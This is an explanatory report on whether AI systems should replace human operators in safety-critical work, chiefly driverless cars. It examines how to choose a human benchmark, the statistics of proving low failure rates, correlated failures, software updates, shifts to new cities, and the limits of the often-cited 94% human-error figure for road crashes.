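# Replacing Human Operators with AI in Safety-Critical Work: What the Evidence Shows and What Would Be Enough

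## The argument for replacing human operators

Safety-critical work is work in which a mistake can kill or injure people, or cause losses far beyond the person who made it. Examples include driving, flying, directing air traffic and trading in financial markets. For most of their history, these tasks have depended on a human operator, who controls or decides in real time. Machines now share much of the work. Autopilots fly most of a long flight, computer programs place many of the orders on stock exchanges, and Waymo carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities.

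Some people conclude that the human operator should go once a machine performs measurably better. The conclusion matters most for organisations with a safety mandate, meaning a legal or institutional duty to keep risk to the public below some level. Airlines, aviation authorities and road regulators are in that position. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People cause many accidents.
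2. It is possible to measure a machine's performance against theirs.
3. A system that does measurably better reduces harm.
4. Organisations with a safety mandate will therefore adopt such a system, and they should.

### Who makes the argument

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the broadest version of the argument. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he told a conference of economists, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." His reason was that human judgement is noisy, meaning that people who see the same case twice give different answers. He cited a finding that a simple equation fitted to a clinician's predictions, rather than to the actual outcomes, predicts those outcomes better than the clinician does. The equation contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, but it is consistent. This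 is good evidence about repeated judgements of a fixed kind, but it is less clear whether it applies to steering a car through a street, where no two cases are quite alike.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, studied when to introduce driverless cars. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, they found that introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

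The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made the most prominent recent version of the argument in a New York Times essay of December 2025, which compared driverless taxis to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the benefit is too large to withhold. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, set this beside a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, one of whose authors uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have stopped for an investigation. This objection is weak, because a trial compares deaths among treated patients with deaths among untreated ones, and a count of deaths alone cannot show whether the treatment is harmful. But the analogy does not wholly favour Slotkin either, because investigators in a drug trial normally assign patients at random and answer to independent monitors.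 As Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) pointed out, Waymo's own employees wrote the study on which Slotkin and his fellow clinicians rely. The clinicians want federal rules that would make every company report comparable data.

### What counts as replacement

Automation can replace a human operator to different degrees, and driving has the clearest terms for them. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into levels, three of which matter here. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' SuperCruise, the system steers and controls speed, but a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the system drives without constant supervision in specified conditions, while a person remains in the driver's seat and must intervene on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving under certain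 conditions, with no human supervision. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the research body of American motor insurers, puts Waymo's taxis at Level 4 and notes that Level 5, driving under all conditions, does not yet exist.

In supervised automation, such as Level 2, the system does the task while a person watches. In unsupervised automation, such as Level 4, the system does the whole task within set conditions, and no person stands ready to take over at once. Level 3 falls between the two. The set conditions are called the operating domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds, airspace or markets for which a system has approval. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for traffic jams on freeways and a feature for a single neighbourhood in good weather.

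The levels in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* describe each party's role, so a higher level does not mean a safer car. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, however badly he or she performs it. Supervision also has its own dangers. IIHS names the monotony of watching and the tendency to trust the technology too much. JOLT Digest describes the same pattern in the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Keeping a person at the controls is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, and a crash under Level 2 is little evidence of how safe Level 4 is.

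### Testing the premises

The least disputed of the four steps is the claim that people cause many accidents. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) calls human error a predominant source of risk in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. But investigators can confuse an operator's slip with a design fault, because a badly designed control often leads a person to do the wrong thing. A slip is a wrong action during use, such as missing a red light or pressing the wrong switch, while a design fault is an error in a system's specification, software or hardware that exists before anyone uses it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this lesson to AI. If she is right, removing the operator removes the slips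 but not necessarily the conditions behind them. People also correct many of their own mistakes before they cause harm, and *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) objects for this reason to comparisons that score a person at a single point in time.

Comparing a machine with people requires the machine's failure rate and a human benchmark, which is the failure rate of people doing the same task in comparable conditions. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) calls the human driver "the control group." A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of activity over which somebody has counted them, such as miles, flight hours or orders. For American driving in 2024, Defant gives a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one death every 84 million miles.

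Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the argument, asks which human drivers an automated system should be compared with. A 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times more safely than a 16-year-old, according to slides by Koopman (2024), and the death rate per mile differs by a factor of 3.4 between American states. A national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and icy roads, so a new automated car on slow streets in good weather could beat it without driving especially well. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends a benchmark from the system's own operating domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to drive in. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules on automated driving both use human performance as their baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current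 Automated Driving* (2025) found that only the EU text ties that baseline to the operating domain.

Measurement is still possible. IIHS matched locations and kinds of crash, and found that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers. But a measurement can go out of date when the software changes. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the transport writer David Zipper (2026) reports Koopman's advice that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because the old record comes from software that no longer drives the car.

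A lower failure rate usually reduces harm, but total harm is the rate multiplied by the exposure, and cheap automation may increase exposure. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer in a country that drives 30% more because of them. Crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. By the same arithmetic, a 20% improvement breaks even when driving grows by 25%. A system that cut crashes by two thirds would break even only if driving tripled, so the objection is much weaker against large improvements than against small ones.

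The distribution of harm is harder to dismiss. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines an America without human drivers in which road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that people mean more by safety than a lower total number of deaths. He calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots".

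Slotkin (2026) sees a double standard in such demands, writing in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people expect flawless machines while accepting about 115 deaths a day caused by human drivers. Yet Slotkin and Koopman are closer than the tone suggests. Koopman does not ask for perfection, and he accepts that a system that has matched human drivers on overall harm need not wait for further gains on that measure. But he does not think this measure is enough. He also wants, among other things, no added risk to any identifiable group and no driving for which a person would lose their licence. They disagree about how many thresholds a system must pass, which a single figure for average harm cannot settle.

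A machine that outperforms a human operator may still do more good working alongside the operator than replacing them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes measuring how much safer the whole system becomes when AI adds an extra layer of checking. The argument for replacement compares the machine only with the operator, but it needs evidence that the machine alone outperforms the two together, which is a stronger claim.

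### Prediction and recommendation

Evidence that organisations will adopt AI is not evidence that they should, or vice versa. Kahneman, for example, had recommended replacement in general terms, but he told Adams (2021), in *Daniel Kahneman 'Clearly AI is going to win'*, that for driverless cars "being a lot safer than people is not going to be enough." Slotkin is more confident, predicting that driving will increasingly become a choice, and one that drivers will have to explain.

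Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known sceptics about the prediction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider social process by which its use spreads. They hold that diffusion is slow in safety-critical areas because firms must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Radiology is an early example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now employs 55% more of them than it did then, even though it uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Politics can also slow diffusion. O'Malley (2026), in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, supports driverless taxis in Britain but reports that the GMB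 union has called for a slower rollout to protect drivers' jobs.

The recommendation to replace human operators faces moral and legal objections. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Noah Goodall points out that the claim that overall benefits outweigh any risks assumes a purely utilitarian view, in which only the number of lives saved matters. He notes that society might not accept a fall in deaths among car occupants if deaths among cyclists rose. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that statistical superiority alone does not create a duty to use AI under the English law of negligence. An organisation could therefore have good reason to adopt a better system without being legally required to do so.

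### Two objections and a first reply

A machine may have a design fault that nobody has found. Tests reveal only the faults they trigger, so one that requires a rare combination of events can go undetected for millions of miles, and every copy of the system will have it. Boeing's 737 MAX had passed certification before a flaw in its flight-control design contributed to two crashes within five months. On this view, a good record is weak evidence against catastrophe, because a system with a fatal flaw can have the same record as one without it until something triggers the flaw.

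The other objection is that machines make mistakes that people neither make nor foresee. Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or disengage are routine for a human driver. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The car ran her over, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Most human drivers would have stopped. Roads, licensing tests and the habits of other drivers developed around human mistakes, so they give little protection against mistakes no human would make.

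Proponents can reply that people fail unpredictably too. Nobody knows which driver will fall asleep tonight, and no licensing test searches a new driver for hidden faults. Kahneman calls this kind of unpredictability noise. The reply is correct about individuals, but millions of drivers fail more or less independently, so their total is steady. Defant gives 39,254 American road deaths for 2024 and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025. Copies of one system can instead fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a given day. The average is one crash a day, and a day with more than five is very rare. Now suppose 1,000 identical cars share a fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing each day and crashes all of them when it does. The average is still one crash a day, but all 1,000 cars crash at once, roughly every three years. Engineers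 call this a correlated failure, and it can't be detected from the failure rate alone because the rate is the same in both cases.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation at dark traffic signals. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and cars stopped at intersections across the city. Slotkin stresses that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash or an injury, while Zipper stresses that the stopped cars jammed major junctions. Both accounts are accurate, but a crash rate would not reflect the jams, even if one of the stopped cars had held up an ambulance.

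Evidence could decide between the objections and the reply. If the total failure rate, counting strange failures as well as familiar ones, is low over enough exposure, strangeness alone is a poor reason to prefer people. Because failures can cluster, the worst single event matters as well as the average. It also matters whether the record holds after software updates and in new places. Failures on the road could then be compared with a list of hazards the developer drew up before deployment. If failures keep falling outside the list after years of service, the critics are right that nobody can foresee them, but if such failures become rarer as exposure grows, the reply becomes more convincing.

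### Driving, aviation and finance as tests

The argument faces different difficulties in driving, aviation and finance. Small driving accidents are frequent enough for a taxi fleet to establish a usable crash rate within a few years, although deaths take far longer to count. Slotkin said in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that American roads kill the equivalent of a full plane of people every day, but airliners themselves crash so seldom that researchers can rarely compare two designs by counting crashes, and a single accident may kill hundreds. The human benchmark is also much harder to beat in aviation, because professional crews already fly with extensive automation. In finance, the harm is mostly monetary and can spread well beyond the firm at fault. A faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone stops it, other firms' programs react to the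 resulting prices, and investors who had no dealings with the firm lose money. A count of one firm's errors per million orders would miss most of that damage.

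## How much operating experience a proof of safety needs

A system that has never failed may be very safe, or it may not have run long enough to fail. To tell which, statisticians calculate how likely a clean record would be if the system were too dangerous to accept. This gives the minimum operating experience needed to support any claim about safety, and the minimum is very large for claims about deaths and air disasters.

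### A record with no failures

Suppose a system fails at a rate of R per mile, and every mile carries the same risk whatever happened on the others. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − R, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n. For small R this is very close to e^(−Rn). An assessor who wants 95% confidence sets this chance at 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, Rn has to be about 3, which gives the zero-failure rule:

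n ≈ 3/R

The rule works equally well for flight hours or stock-market orders. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of R or worse would produce such a clean record at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe, which would also depend on how likely the system was to be safe before the record was collected.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes this calculation for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test takes far fewer miles for more common events, 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.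 Requiring 99% confidence would raise the 275 million miles to 422 million, while accepting 50%, as carmakers sometimes do for a component, would cut it to 64 million.

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, proving that rate takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to accumulate. The 275 million miles needed to prove the human death rate on the roads take 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour, so the aviation target requires roughly 270 times as much operating time.

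### When failures occur

Real systems fail, and each failure increases the exposure needed to prove safety. The number of failures in a given exposure follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, independent events. From the number of failures observed, an assessor can calculate the expected number that would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. Dividing this upper limit by R gives the exposure needed.

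| Failures observed | Upper limit on expected failures (95%) | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Flight hours needed for one failure per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 3.00 billion |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 4.74 billion |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 6.30 billion |

After a single death, the developer must drive another 160 million miles. Safe systems can also fail the zero-failure test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

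Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how many miles would give a better system a fair chance of proving itself. If H is the human rate and λ is the system's true rate, their formula is:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

With the 1.645, a system that is no better than people has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a system that is better an 80% chance. Showing that a car is 20% safer than people takes over 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it takes 5 billion, but the safer car passes only half the time. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

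Driving can prove a driverless car safer than human drivers if the improvement is large, although these figures are the source of the common claim that it can't. By the Poisson limits in the table, a car with a death rate 80% below the human one has about an 87% chance of passing a test of 578 million miles that allows two deaths. A big commercial fleet can reach that distance, although Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 test cars could not. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) by June 2026, and it accepts that this is too few for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

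### Comparing two rates

The calculations so far treat the human crash rate as known, but it is also estimated from a count of crashes. Suppose the machine has x crashes in m miles and people have y crashes in n miles. If the machine's true rate is ρ times the human rate, each of the x + y crashes has a probability q = ρm/(ρm + n) of being the machine's. So x is like the number of heads in x + y tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, gives the range of q consistent with the count. The formula ρ = (n/m) × q/(1 − q) converts this into a range for ρ.

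In Waymo's worked example of this method, its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, while the human benchmark was 1.649 per million miles over 17.8 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 71% lower, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 80%. The relative error of such a ratio is roughly √(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the two crash counts. Waymo had 34 crashes and the human drivers had about 29,000, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 34. When Waymo varied the amount of human driving in the example, going above 100 million miles made almost no difference to the interval, so extra human data cannot make up for a short machine record. Nor does the comparison require Waymo's mileage to be close to the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year.

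An interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for error in the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock gave reasons to expect such error, including an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Defant's figure for 2024 is 1.19. At the 2024 rate, the 275 million miles needed would become about 252 million.

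### Why testing alone cannot reach the lowest rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. They took a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure per ten billion hours. If software just met this requirement, testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and an estimate based on one failure is very rough.

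They then examined ways around this. Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that receives one input a day in about 1.3 years, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers repair faults, don't solve the problem either. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

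A more promising idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version errs independently once in a million runs, two will err together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers working apart can make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Testers also can't confirm independence at the level that matters, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers choosing how to build such software must rely on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can check.

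Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, look beyond testing to reliability growth models, long trouble-free operation, models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one of them can, but the claims are still not strong enough for the most demanding systems. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise accepts that testing can establish an upper limit on a failure rate, but not one low enough for aircraft electronics.

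This limits what anyone can prove about a system, whether it runs conventional software or AI. A flight computer may in fact fail less than once in a billion hours, even if nobody can prove it. But the limit weakens the case for replacing pilots, which depends on comparing the machine's performance with theirs. For the rarest and worst failures, nobody can make that comparison by testing before the machine enters service.

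### Adding evidence from before the road test

Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 argument, later helped to develop a partial answer. A developer usually knows something about a car before it drives on public roads, from simulation, design checks and experience with similar systems. The zero-failure rule leaves out this knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include it by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate. Statisticians often choose a convenient curve instead, and when there are no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

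Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what he or she can defend, for example 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal, and p the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least:

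θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − ε)n))

This worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a rate just above p. A car with that rate is too dangerous to accept, but it can still keep a clean record for a long time.

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, are enough to reach 95% confidence. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. With 50%, it is about 273 million, almost the same as under the zero-failure rule.

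Most of the reduction in the miles needed comes from the prior. In the favourable case, the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than people, and the driving only brings the assessor to 95% confidence in the much weaker claim that it is at least as safe. Proving the stronger claim by driving alone would take more than 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor's initial confidence could come from a simple back-up system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by established methods. This is reasonable if the back-up catches most dangerous failures, but much less so if no part of the car detects them, as when the Cruise car failed to notice the pedestrian beneath it.

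The method also assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every mile, and it needs a floor, a rate below which no real car could go. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death per million billion miles, since a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect. The floor hardly affects the result when the record is clean, but it has a large effect after a death. To support a claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the Poisson limit requires about 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion even with 90% prior confidence. The conservative method requires more because the least favourable prior now treats the good car as nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect car would almost never have killed anyone.

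*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this sensitivity more plainly. It studies software that monitors a car and decides whether to intervene, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that the software failed. If both assume a minimum only for the total failure rate, one failure reduces the first assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. The second assessor's confidence recovers after a finite number of successes. Less detailed records can therefore lead to a more optimistic assessment, even when the method is meant to be cautious.

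If the assessor also assumes a floor on the rate of each kind of failure, recovery becomes possible again. The paper's example sets these floors at one in a million billion decisions, far below any rate a test could measure. A company and a regulator who disagreed about the floors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same record, and more driving would not resolve their disagreement.

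### When an update changes the system

These counts hold only if the system stays the same, but developers keep changing driving software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. Koopman's advice to reset the odometer after a major update follows from the same reasoning.

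Waymo instead pools the miles of all its software releases. It points out that dividing the record reduces statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that researchers pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to pool when measuring whether driverless taxis have reduced crashes so far, but weaker reasons to trust the next release. Waymo treats new releases as a separate question and relies on a safety case for them, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

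Zhao and colleagues take a position between these two. In their approach, the number of miles a new version needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. They consider an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, those miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

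The last figure is more than the old version originally needed because the old version also had a 90% prior in its favour. The only support for the new version is the belief that it is probably no worse, and the old miles do nothing to reduce the remaining 20% of doubt. Under their formula, the requirement never falls below about 160 million miles, however long the old version's record is. Most of the benefit of a long record therefore depends on being almost certain that the update did no harm, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than the old mileage.

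Later methods, which Salako and Muhammad survey, try to use more of the evidence from before a change to assess the new version. Some can do this if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. Bishop and colleagues combine the argument with staged deployment, in which the company limits exposure at first and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next. Limiting exposure also limits the harm if the new version turns out to be worse, which a calculation from past miles cannot do.

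### When a new city changes the risk

The same arithmetic applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, since the assessor must again judge the probability that the risk is no higher. Insurers face this problem because they have to set a price before the car has driven any miles there. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (June 2026) studied 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The crashes include minor ones and some that were another driver's fault, so the crash rates are far higher than insurance claim rates.

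Crash rates differed widely between cities. San Francisco had 6.98 crashes per million miles and Phoenix had 2.90. Austin had the highest rate, 10.15, but that figure is probably too high because Jang estimated each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's past total, and Austin's share was growing, from 6.3% in December 2025 to 7.8% by June 2026. Human crash rates also vary between cities. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with a reported injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A higher crash rate in a new city therefore doesn't prove that the machine has lost its advantage over human drivers there.

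Jang's method blends each city's own record with the average for all four. The weight on a city's own record was lowest in Austin, at 0.12, and highest in Phoenix, where even 47 million miles brought it only to 0.46. To predict the crash rate in a new city, the model relies most on data from cities with similar features, such as road layout, population density and past crashes. The 95% ranges for these predictions are very wide. The central estimate for Miami is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a range from 0.045 to 11.3, and for Boston it is 1.18, with a range from 0.14 to 8.3.

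Even the central estimates are hard to believe. The observed rate in San Francisco, the city Boston most resembles, is about six times the estimate for Boston. This is probably because the model attributes much of the observed crash rate to the main software version but leaves this effect out when it predicts for a new city. Jang also could not show that the similarity measure improves the predictions, because the test was too noisy with only four cities. Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve would be needed.

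The paper also shows that outsiders can learn little about software updates from public crash reports. Jang argues that each release abruptly changes the risk an insurer covers, but the reports distinguish only three versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the records. A release that made the cars noticeably worse might not show up in this data. Waymo knows how many miles each release has driven, so it could compare releases itself.

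Local experience corrects a poor prediction quickly when the events are common. In Jang's model, a first million miles in Boston without a crash would lower the estimate from 1.18 to 0.55 crashes per million miles, and three crashes would raise it to 2.19. But at human drivers' fatality rate, a million miles would result in only about 0.01 deaths on average, so an insurer would learn almost nothing about the risk of a fatal crash.

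## What accident statistics say about human error

Human error is usually said to be involved in 94% of accidents on American roads and up to 80% in aviation. These percentages have some basis in investigations, but they don't show that removing the human operator would prevent a similar share of accidents. Supporters of replacement often make that inference because it takes so much driving or flying to prove a machine safer than people.

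### The 94% figure for driving

The driving figure comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. From July 2005 to December 2007, its researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach crashes before the police cleared the scene. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), the survey included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance crew had been sent, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The researchers interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the vehicles and the road. The 5,471 crashes they investigated represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

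For each crash, the researchers identified the event that made a collision unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. They then normally chose one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for that event. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, reports that they assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2%, and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. Singh writes that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and warns against treating it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

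Two crashes on wet roads show how much depends on which factor researchers choose as the single critical reason. In one, a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres spun while overtaking in heavy rain. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver, for going too fast for the conditions, and listed the tyres as an associated factor. In *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, the IIHS scientist Mueller (2022) describes another crash from the survey, in which a car with bald rear tyres skidded on standing water. The researchers chose the tyres as the critical reason for that crash and listed speed as an associated factor. NHTSA acknowledges that the choice can be subjective. The researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they probably missed some internal faults.

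Even if every crash were coded perfectly, the survey would not show how many crashes automation could prevent. People drove every car in the survey, so a person was usually the last one who could have avoided the collision. If automated systems drove every car, the same coding would assign most crashes to the automation. The share of crashes assigned to drivers also does not measure how well people drive. Drivers who crash once every million miles and drivers who crash once every ten million could both be responsible for 94% of their crashes. A replacement has to crash less often than human drivers do, including crashes caused by its own errors.

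Public officials often left out Singh's warnings. Streetsblog (2020) reports that in 2017 the NHTSA official Jack Danielson told Congress that human choice and error caused over 90% of serious crashes. The word "serious" is also doubtful, since 48% of the drivers in the survey were unhurt and 0.8% died. In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, objected to similar wording on NHTSA's website. "It's dangerous," she said in an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado. NHTSA removed the 94% figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still attributes 94% of serious crashes to human error.

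### What better perception alone would prevent

Mueller and colleagues used the same survey to ask which crashes a driverless car would avoid. As IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, they reviewed more than 5,000 case files and sorted the drivers' contributions into five groups:

- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or failing to notice a hazard in time
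- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as a badly judged swerve
- incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but took the same risks as human drivers. Such vehicles would prevent the 23% of crashes that involved only sensing and perceiving errors, and another 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The remaining two thirds might still happen.

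The industry group Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020) objected to the assumption about risk. It pointed out that engineers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, and that the study linked such behaviour to 38% of crashes. PAVE added this to the study's own figure, which PAVE gave as 34%, and arrived at 72%. The objection is reasonable, since nobody has to build a driverless car that speeds. But Mueller's team agreed that better decisions could prevent many more crashes if designers put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive quickly. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what companies will choose to build.

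Both estimates are rough. The lower one excludes every crash in which a perception error combined with some other error, although a car that detected the hazard sooner might have avoided some of these, for example by not needing a swerve that the driver misjudged. The higher one assumes that obeying the law would prevent every crash that involved speeding or an illegal manoeuvre, even if the driver had also misjudged another car. Both estimates would probably be higher if the survey had covered midnight to 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy drivers are more common.

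Both also assume that the automated car adds no errors of its own. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 had trouble identifying her, did not predict that she would cross its path, and failed to take the right evasive action. Those failures fall into three of the five groups. But IIHS found in 2026 that Waymo's cars had about two thirds fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The measures differ slightly because Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, but the result suggests that automated cars can avoid more than the one third of crashes estimated earlier.

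The size of the benefit also depends on whether it is measured in crashes or deaths. Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020) reported that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, said even cutting deaths by a third would be something to be proud of. But the insurance study estimated the share of crashes prevented, and the share of deaths prevented could be higher or lower.

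### Pilot error

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, says that accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. It adds that people have used this figure to justify plans for aircraft with a much smaller role for pilots, or none. But most accidents have several contributing factors, and human error can be one of them without being the only cause.

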